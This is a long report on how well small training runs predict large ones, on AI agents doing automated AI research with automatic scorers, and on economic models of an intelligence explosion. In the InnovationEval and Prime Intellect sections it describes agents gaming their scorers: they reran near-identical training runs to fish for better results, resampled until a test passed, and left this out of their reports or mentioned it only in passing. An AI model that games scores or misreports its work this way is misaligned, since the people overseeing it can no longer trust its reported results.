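Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of choosing a dataset by fitting scaling laws to results at several model sizes, and none beat ranking the datasets at one small size with the same compute. This is surprising, because a ranking at one size cannot predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow. Such overtaking may be rare enough that errors in the fitted curves outweigh the benefit of predicting it. The measured curves often crossed, but it was hard to tell real crossings from random variation.

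The choice of score also mattered. A small model may fail every programming problem whichever dataset it was trained on, so counting correct answers may not show which dataset is better. But the model may still give the correct answer a higher probability after training on a better dataset. When scored by this probability, tests using only 0.01% of the large model's compute ranked more than 80% of pairs of datasets correctly on two programming benchmarks and several others. This score did not help with two mathematics benchmarks, where small models remained little better than guessing.

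Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that such tests use the same hyperparameters for every dataset, whereas developers tune them for the dataset they choose. In one comparison, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the order of two datasets even though the model stayed the same size. They explain this with an approximation for how much one training step improves the loss:

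improvement ≈ aη − bη²

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training text matches the text used for testing, and b measures how much a large step overshoots. Suppose one dataset has a = 10 and b = 500, and another has a = 8 and b = 200. At a learning rate of 0.001, the first dataset gives the larger improvement, 0.0095 compared with 0.0078. At 0.01, the second does, with 0.06 compared with 0.05.

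Wang and colleagues therefore train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the ranking depends mainly on a. These models learn very little, but they rank datasets more accurately. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation with fully tuned larger models was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 at very low ones. That raises the expected gain from choosing a dataset by nearly a quarter without more testing. To get the same gain at ordinary rates, a developer would have to test about three times as many datasets. The largest models in the study had only about 1 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the correlation stays this high for models hundreds of times larger.

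### Keeping repetition the same

Good text is scarce, so a long training run may use the same articles many times. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make a short test misleading. Suppose a developer plans to train on 16 billion tokens, of which 10% will come from a high-quality collection of 100 million tokens. The full run will go through that collection 16 times. A test with 1 billion tokens will go through it only once, so the collection will look more useful than it will be in the full run, and the developer will choose too much of it.

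Zhou and colleagues corrected this by shrinking the collection along with the run. If the test uses only 6.25 million tokens of the good text, it repeats them 16 times, as the full run would. They then tested mixtures of Wikipedia articles and ordinary web pages on a model with 1.17 billion parameters, using a sixteenth of the planned training for each mixture. The correction reduced the error in the test's estimate of the best share of web pages from 85 percentage points to 10.

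The correction increased the error for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. Developers could also get good results without the correction by running tests of several lengths and extrapolating, but those tests needed at least 19% of the full run's tokens for each mixture.

Even with the right number of repetitions, a test can mislead if the model is too small. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compares models with 35 million and 80 million parameters. The smaller model did better when trained on Wikipedia-based text 36 times rather than 24. For the larger model, 24 repetitions were better by 0.139 in loss, a considerable difference. The ranking reversed with little more than a doubling in model size. Larger models can memorise repeated text more easily, which may explain why they benefit from fewer repetitions.

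### Methods whose benefit depends on scale

A small test can also identify the better method but badly underestimate its advantage. Gundlach and colleagues compared two designs for language models. An LSTM, the leading design before 2017, reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. A Transformer, which replaced it, can use all the earlier tokens directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4, which takes a larger run. The researchers extrapolate that the ratio was about 77 at the scale of typical notable models in 2017 and has grown much further since.

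The advantage grows because the two designs have different exponents in their scaling laws. If the reducible loss falls as C^−a with the old method and as C^−b with the new one, the factor by which the new method saves compute is proportional to

C^(1 − a/b)

Suppose a is 0.07 and b is 0.10, so the saving grows as C^0.3. A new method that needs twice as much compute as the old one in a small test would need the same amount at ten times the compute, and only about a thirtieth as much at a million times the compute. Most researchers would drop such a method after the small test, and nobody knows how many they have already rejected.

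Most improvements do not behave this way. Gundlach and colleagues also tested newer activation functions, ways of marking word order and other changes made to the Transformer since 2017. Each saved less than half of the compute, and together they saved about the same proportion at every size tested. Small runs would have measured these changes correctly, but testing them one at a time would still have exaggerated their total value. The separate gains, including the gain from switching from LSTMs, multiply to a 21.7-fold saving, but the combined saving was 7.9-fold.

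A mistake in an early scaling law shows how small runs can mislead developers about large ones. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers concluded that developers with more compute should use most of it for larger models and relatively little for more text. DeepMind's researchers found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers attributed OpenAI's error partly to the small size of its test models. The two rules give similar results in the range that OpenAI tested but diverge beyond it. By 2023, according to Gundlach and colleagues, a typical notable model built by the older rule would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one built by the newer rule to reach the same loss.

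An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), treated changes in the exponents as negligible and estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a factor of 3,360 at 2023 scale, and attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to Transformers and the correction of the scaling rule. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as efficiency gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest, which compound over ten years to 58-fold and about 9,500-fold.

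This evidence itself relies on small runs. Gundlach and colleagues' models had at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2017 and 2023 are extrapolations, and small errors in the exponents would change them a lot. They also had little guidance on how to tune large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Their estimate for 2017 is close to earlier estimates of 20 to 60, which makes it more credible than the one for 2023.

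Network design, as well as scale, can change a ranking. *OmniOpt* (2026) compares training algorithms across eight combinations of model size and network design. One algorithm, SOAP, ranked high in all eight, while the rank of another, Muon, depended on the design. A developer who changes the network design may therefore have to repeat earlier tests.

### Abilities that small models lack

Many abilities appear only in larger models, and König and colleagues note that researchers can't study them in models too small to have them. Some of these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the test. On a mathematics problem with ten steps, a model that gets each step right half the time will solve about one problem in 1,000, while a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve about one in three. Scoring single steps would show steady improvement, while the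 share of solved problems would stay near zero and then rise quickly.

Better scoring therefore helps sometimes, as it did with the programming benchmarks, but it wasn't enough for the mathematics benchmarks. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) also reports that very small runs become inaccurate guides when developers choose a data mixture for mathematics and programming as well as general ability. Some teams use medium-sized models instead, but many research groups can't afford them.

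Later stages of training are harder still to test on small models. After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. If a small model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, almost every attempt fails, so a short experiment can hardly distinguish a good method from a bad one. Most scaling laws forecast pretraining loss, which does not measure how much a model will gain from later training. Gundlach and colleagues leave these stages out of their estimates and suggest that recent improvements in reinforcement learning may depend on scale too.

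Replacing one stage of training with another can cause a different error. To test whether a model memorises private text, researchers often add the text in a short extra round of training after pretraining, because repeating the pretraining would cost too much. König and colleagues point out that the extra round usually repeats the text several times, just before the test. In pretraining, the model may see it once and then forget it. These experiments therefore tend to exaggerate the privacy risk, even when run on the full-sized model.

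### How small an experiment can be

Small runs alone can't show whether their results will hold for a large model, so researchers also have to run larger experiments, as König and colleagues stress. A few may be enough if researchers combine them with many small ones. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) reviews ways of doing this with engineering simulations, and the same statistics could apply to training runs.

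Suppose a developer wants to know how much a new method lowers the loss on average across many kinds of text. The developer tries it on 100 kinds with small models, and on five of those with large models as well. The average improvement is 0.050 in all the small runs, 0.060 in the small runs on those five kinds, and 0.040 in the large runs. The five kinds were evidently a little more favourable than usual, so the estimate from the large runs needs a correction:

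0.040 + 0.9 × (0.050 − 0.060) = 0.031

The factor of 0.9 is the correlation between small and large results, assuming that both vary by the same amount. The small runs exaggerate the improvement, but the exaggeration cancels when the developer subtracts one small-run average from the other, so it doesn't bias the estimate. The combined estimate is about as precise as 22 large runs alone if the correlation is 0.9, but less precise than seven if it is 0.5. Because the method estimates an average, it can't identify which untested candidate will overtake the others at full size.

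How much smaller than the full run an experiment can be depends on the decision it informs. Researchers have forecast the pretraining loss of a fixed method with a thousandth of the full run's compute or less. About 2% was enough to rank most pairs of datasets correctly, and on some benchmarks 0.01% was enough with a suitable score. But halving the size of a model changed which number of repetitions was best. Some economic models of AI research use a single factor for how far results extrapolate, which can at best be an average over such cases.

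Public evidence on rankings also comes from models much smaller than the largest ones. The biggest runs by Magnusson and colleagues used about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a twentieth of what Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023. Developers can reduce the risk by testing a promising method at several sizes, which shows whether its advantage shrinks as runs get larger. If it saves 20% of the compute in the smallest runs, 14% in runs ten times as large and 8% in runs a hundred times as large, it will probably save nothing at full size.

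The best size for a test also depends on how many ideas the developer has. Suppose the tests can use as much compute in total as one full run. If each test uses 2% of a full run, the developer can test 50 ideas, and at a fidelity of 0.8 the expected gain is 1.80σ. If each test uses only 0.01% and fidelity falls to 0.5, the developer could test 10,000 ideas, for an expected gain of 1.93σ. But with only 50 ideas to test, the smaller runs would give just 1.12σ. Very small runs are therefore most useful when ideas are plentiful, as they are for AI agents that write their own changes to a training program and judge each one by a five-minute run.

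## AI systems that search with automatic scoring

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that can run programs and carry out many steps on its own. Agents can write a new version of a program within minutes, and an *automatic scorer*, a program that grades each version without human judgement, can remove the need for a person in the design loop. The model proposes a change to the code, the scorer grades the result, and the next round starts from the best versions. This resembles selective breeding, but a language model can also read the earlier versions and their scores before it proposes the next change.

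### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced the best-known system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scorer.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database, along with several others as examples, and puts them and their scores into a prompt.
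3. A language model proposes an edit.
4. The scorer runs the edited program and returns one or more scores.
5. AlphaEvolve adds the new program and its scores to the database, and the cycle repeats.

The database keeps a varied set of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search does not settle on one approach too early. AlphaEvolve can also run a multi-fidelity search, which uses short tests before long ones.

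Better proposals made it practical to use more computing on each test. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small language models and needed millions of proposals, so each test had to take less than about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, so it can use around 100 hours of computing to test each candidate. A million 20-minute tests take about 333,000 hours of computing, the same as about 3,300 tests of 100 hours each.

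One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up the training of Gemini, Google's language model. Training involves multiplying very large tables of numbers, and a small program called a kernel splits each multiplication into pieces that fit on the chip. The best size for the pieces depends on the shape of the tables. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the size, and the scorer timed each rule on Google's chips, so it measured exactly what the engineers wanted to improve. The rule changed only how the kernel divided the work, so it could not gain speed by producing wrong answers. The engineers used half of their table shapes for the search and kept the other half to check the result.

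The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A 23% speedup cuts a kernel's running time by about 19%, so this kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. The search took days. Novikov and colleagues say the same work had previously taken engineers several months, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier time as weeks.

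Google could not try out thousands of scheduling rules in its working data centres, so a simulator scored them using records of past workloads. The best rule beat the existing one on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google adopted it, measurements confirmed that it recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

In mathematics, a computer can often check a construction exactly. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 problems and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. The search program that found it had gone through 15 successive changes, so the formula for a single round of testing would underestimate the gain from such a search.

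### Successors to AlphaEvolve

A year later, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system also found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. In July 2026 Google began selling it to any of its cloud customers. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports that Klarna, a payments company, tested about 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, or one every five minutes, and doubled a model's training speed.

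These figures come from Google and its customers, and nobody has published the failed searches. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, warns that reports of AI's contributions to AI research are biased towards successes.

Other developers have released open-source systems such as OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Researchers disagree about how much the evolutionary part contributes. On two problems, Novikov and colleagues got worse results when every proposal started from the same initial program, but *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) argues that simpler methods can compete.

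### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. An agent edits a 630-line program that trains a small language model. The Garry's List article *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* explains that every training run lasts exactly five minutes and receives one score, the model's loss on text kept out of training. The program calculates this loss per byte of text, so changing how it divides text into tokens does not distort comparisons between runs.

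In *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Kahn (2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and kept 20 changes. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. The agent could alter the network's design, the training algorithm and the hyperparameters, and Kahn describes the kept changes as tweaks. Some may have been kept by luck, since a small improvement in a five-minute run can be random. The result on the larger model shows that the changes helped together, but not that each one did. The larger model was also still fairly small.

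Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered automated machine learning, which has for years used programs to search for better networks and settings. Karpathy replied that those programs were far weaker, because they could not write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments as a language model can. He expects AI companies to let many agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". That would also be a multi-fidelity search, and its success would depend on how well small runs predict large ones.

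Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compares 18 language models on a similar task. Each agent had to reduce the number of steps needed to train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28. The agents had no internet access and started from a method that takes 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600 steps. The table gives the best run for five of the models.

| Model | Steps needed after one day of research | Fewest steps | Days of research | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
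|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes all resembled published ones, such as limits on the size of each update and a learning rate that stays high for longer. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a different contest, to train an image-recognition network quickly, two models got most of their gains just by shortening a training schedule that was longer than necessary.

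### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians have an automatic scorer that makes almost no errors. In the programming language Lean, a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, so a model can make any number of attempts with almost no risk that a wrong one passes. In September 2026, OpenAI published a machine-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines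 long, but Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

### InnovationEval

Many research ideas take longer to test than a change to a kernel. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a new way to improve a language model after pretraining. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method, invented by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two main models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the paper on SDPO and could not use the internet.

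Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), enough for 36,000 five-minute runs on a single chip. If each idea takes 100 GPU-hours to test, that is enough to test only 30 ideas.

Fable 5's method did not improve on the starting point. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains that broke the task's rules, that figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods the agent had access to.

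Newer models did not solve the task either, although the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments.

This is only one task, and SDPO is a demanding standard because researchers publish the methods that work. A typical human project with the same budget might also have fallen short of it.

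### How search exploits a scorer's errors

Both main agents in InnovationEval also inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs when they stopped making progress, which let random variation produce a better result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report did not mention its own.

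Suppose the scores from repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of one point. If an agent runs a useless method ten times and reports the best score, it will overstate the method's score by an average of 1.54 points. This is the optimizer's curse from the start of the report, except that the agents' notes show they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye think the agents were probably exploiting the scoring deliberately, but can't rule out that the agents were confused.

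A search can also exploit a scorer with no random error. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures and scored them on how fast they moved across the ground. A tall creature could get a high score just by falling over, so Sims let each creature settle on the ground before timing it. InfoQ gives a modern example from code search, in which a program is fast but subtly wrong in ways the tests do not catch.

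Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, some agents kept taking samples until a result passed the statistical test. The company then required every claimed record to use eight fixed random starting points, which the agent could not change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. A method with a true loss of exactly 3.28 would meet this stricter limit about once in 1,000 attempts. The rule does not protect against unlimited attempts, because an agent that made 700 claims for such a method would have about an even chance of passing at least once.

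Held-out tests, such as the table shapes that Google kept back, reveal when a program works only on the cases used in the search, but they cannot reveal a fault that both sets of cases share. For example, Sims's tall creatures would have fallen over just as quickly on new terrain.

People can find faults that no test covers, but their time is expensive. AlphaEvolve sped up one widely used part of a language model by 32%. The scorer checked each version on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input. Owen and Bye note that if people have to check all of an AI's research this carefully, the AI saves them much less work.

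Building a good scorer can also take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead the system to valid solutions. A good scorer can then test thousands of candidates, so the average time per test may still be short, even counting the time spent building the scorer.

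### Shadow evaluations

Some research has no obvious score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents worked on the main questions of two unpublished papers, and people who had written those papers graded the results. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. They did not rely on ordinary peer review because it is too noisy. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

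Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two questions. One was how to describe and control the personalities that a language model can adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate credit for GPUs. They did all the engineering themselves, including fixing faulty GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments.

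The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. On the personality question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist.

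Both agents could also ask AI reviewers for comments. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and logs they could. They also repeated one task using GPT-5.6 Sol with different software, and this setup failed in similar ways.

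### Costly tests or weak judgement

The agents did well when a computer could score an idea cheaply, and badly when a test needed a long training run or an expert's opinion. This fits the idea that the cost of testing limits research. But the agents in the main shadow evaluations chose not to run larger tests, even though they used less than half of their budget for running the model and neither used all of its computing resources. In the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent did run out of money after just over two days, mainly because it had spent most of it trying out different hypotheses before testing one on a larger scale.

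Prime Intellect's results are better evidence that judgement matters, because every model had the same test at the same price. The models found similar ideas but ran their experiments differently. Weaker models abandoned an idea after a single run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the method had changed. Some discovered how to cancel much of the noise by comparing two methods from the same random starting point, as the Wrights' balances cancelled changes in the wind.

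More testing also helped, since Fable 5's lead over the original method doubled between the first day and the ninth. But GPT-5.6 Sol needed more steps after six days of research than Fable 5 did after one. The comparison is rough, because results varied a lot between runs of the same model.

Poor judgement does more damage when each test takes more compute. Suppose an agent's ideas are, on average, one standard deviation worse than a human researcher's but vary just as much, and that both have perfectly accurate tests. The agent would have to test about 500 ideas to match the best of the human's 30. If each test takes five minutes on one chip, the agent can finish in less than two days. If each takes 100 GPU-hours, the agent needs 50,000 GPU-hours, while the human needs 3,000. The compute needed per test and the quality of judgement can therefore both explain the contrast, but compute explains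 little of the failure in the main shadow evaluations, where the agents left so much of their budget unused.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the study's leaders expect rapid progress on problems with checkable answers, such as making existing AI systems more efficient. They doubt this alone would lead to explosive progress, but acknowledge nobody yet knows how much AI research depends on open-ended questions.

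A cheap and accurate scorer for research papers could also help improve models' judgement, because developers could use it to train them by reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might eventually be used this way, since they criticised many of the same faults as the experts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Researchers would have to test the AI reviewers on good papers too to measure their fidelity.

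## Economic models of AI research limited by experiments

AI companies want agents to do most of their research. A company could make as many copies of an expert-level agent as its chips could run, so it might soon have far more researchers than it could hire. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many OpenAI could run in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The company can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and agents use roughly 500,000 tokens on eight hours' worth of research tasks. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level agents need no more computing power than today's.

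Testing the AI agents' ideas would still require chips. Economists have therefore asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating if research labour became almost unlimited while experiment compute, the computing power a developer spends on testing ideas, stayed fixed. Many researchers call an acceleration driven by better software alone a software intelligence explosion.

Experiments already seem to use more compute than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about 10% went to the final training runs of released models. The other 90% also paid for synthetic training data and unreleased models, so experiments accounted for at most 90%. These figures come from documents for investors, which included projections for the last months of the year. *Final training runs account for a minority of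 R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports similar results for two smaller Chinese companies, with 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax going to final training runs.

### Substituting labour for compute

If a bakery hires more people to write recipes but doesn't buy another oven, it soon has more recipes than it can bake. The extra people can still help if they make better use of the oven, for instance by rejecting poor recipes on paper. The *elasticity of substitution*, s, measures how easily one input can replace another in this way. A common formula for the research that labour and compute produce together is

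F = [w · E^((s−1)/s) + (1 − w) · L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

Here F is the effective amount of research, E is experiment compute, L is labour, and w is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. When s is 1, the formula becomes E^w · L^(1−w).

Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays at 1, and labour rises from 1 to 10. If the elasticity s is 0.5, the exponent (s − 1)/s is −1, so the sum in brackets is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.55. Raising this to the power −1 gives about 1.8, so ten times as much labour less than doubles research. As labour grows without limit, the second term falls to zero and research approaches a ceiling of 1/0.5 = 2. The table compares other elasticities.

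| Labour (compute fixed at 1) | s = 0.5 | s = 0.83 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Whenever s is below 1, compute eventually limits research, but the ceiling can be low or high. The results for s = 0.83 and s = 1 are hard to tell apart when labour rises tenfold. They differ by a factor of three when labour rises a thousandfold, and the gap grows without limit as labour increases further. Data from ordinary changes in staffing are therefore little help in predicting what millions of agents would do.

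### When progress keeps accelerating

Research could become 30 times faster and still slow down later, as good ideas run out. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to speed up the next one enough to make up for the growing difficulty. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this loop. They start from an AI that can replace human researchers perfectly. More efficient algorithms let a company run more copies of it on the same chips, and the copies then look for still better algorithms. If A is algorithmic efficiency,

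increase in A per year = θ · A^φ · F^λ

The constant θ sets the overall speed. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next step, and ideas get harder to find if φ is below 1. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for waste when many researchers work at once. With all compute held fixed, the condition for explosive growth depends on the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth is explosive if |
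|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − w)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

Suppose φ is 0.3, λ is 0.9 and the weights are equal. If the elasticity is above 1, the sum is 1.2 and growth explodes. If it is exactly 1, the sum is 0.75, so growth eventually slows even though research has no ceiling. Below 1, F stops rising, so growth could explode only if φ were above 1. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

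Chan and colleagues express the same balance as a single number, r = λ/(1 − φ), which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. If r stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else limited progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But those estimates come from a period when labour and compute grew together. If only labour grows, then with an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, a tenfold increase in labour increases research only 3.2-fold. That halves r to between 0.6 and 0.95, and progress slows. The estimates are also very uncertain, and for two of the three areas the plausible range includes values below 1.

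Another model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), requires AI to become both cheaper to run and more capable. If AI only becomes more capable, the number of automated researchers stays fixed. If it only becomes cheaper, a company can run huge numbers of agents, but people still have to do the tasks that agents can't, which limits progress.

### Estimates from four AI companies

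Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies bought. Their data cover 27 firm-years (one company in one year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using much more compute per researcher. If the cost of labour relative to compute rises tenfold, compute per researcher should rise by a factor of 10^s, where s is the elasticity.

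This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1, which would mean that labour and compute are good substitutes and that a fixed supply of chips would not stop an acceleration.

However, researchers may need larger experiments as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore also tried a version in which the input is not raw compute but the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments large enough to be informative about the biggest models:

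number of experiments = x × experiment compute ÷ training compute

The factor x describes how well results from small runs extrapolate. If a company has as much compute for experiments as for training, it can run one full-size experiment. If it can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and it can run 1,000 experiments. A constant x changes neither the estimated elasticity nor the conditions for explosive growth. A rising x would matter. If AI learned to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, the number of useful experiments would grow without more chips.

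When near-frontier experiments were used as the input, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The formula does not allow negative elasticities, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

The same purchases can imply different elasticities of substitution between compute and researchers, depending on whether compute is measured in raw units or in full-size experiments. Suppose researchers' pay stays constant, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a full-size training run becomes 1,000 times as large. A company responds by using 1,000 times as much compute per researcher. Because relative prices changed tenfold and the use of raw compute changed a thousandfold, the elasticity in raw compute is 3. But a full-size experiment now costs 100 times as much,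 and the company still runs the same number per researcher, so the elasticity in experiments is zero.

Neither estimate is reliable. AI companies do not publish their experiment compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company in every year. If the quantity of an input never changes while its price rises sharply, it will look as if nothing can replace that input, so the assumption could by itself push the second estimate towards zero. Epoch AI's figures also suggest a very different ratio, in which everything other than final training runs costs about nine times as much as those runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

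The first estimate also has problems. Companies may have bought more compute because larger models worked better and investors gave them more money, not because chips were cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in a different way, the estimate dropped to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, although the margin of error includes 1. Some of the pay data come from job advertisements, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, but it changed the result completely.

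### Arguments about the compute bottleneck

With so little direct evidence, both sides have argued from other industries and from how AI research works. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, quotes Epoch AI researchers who argue for a bottleneck. They knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. With equal weights on the two inputs, that would limit AI research to five or six times its current pace. They concluded that an acceleration based on software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

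Davidson replies that manufacturing is a poor guide. Economists usually estimate its elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while automated research could multiply labour by many thousands. AI researchers can also often learn the same thing with less compute by running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping weak ones early, as in successive halving. A washing-machine factory, by contrast, can't learn to make washing machines with much less machinery. Davidson therefore thinks a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible and that the elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1.

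Developers already use small runs and early stopping, so some of these savings are no longer available. There may be more room for improvement in choosing experiments, since an agent with better judgement would waste fewer of them. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), two participants said that AI can easily produce many ideas and that telling the good ones from the bad is harder. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews, but some participants saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by adding more chips.

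Davidson also notes that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. This is a reasonable objection to an elasticity of zero, and the decline in near-frontier experiments contradicts the assumption that their number stayed constant. But measured progress can continue for a while without new discoveries. Transformers save more compute as models grow, so developers could benefit from this old discovery by training larger models.

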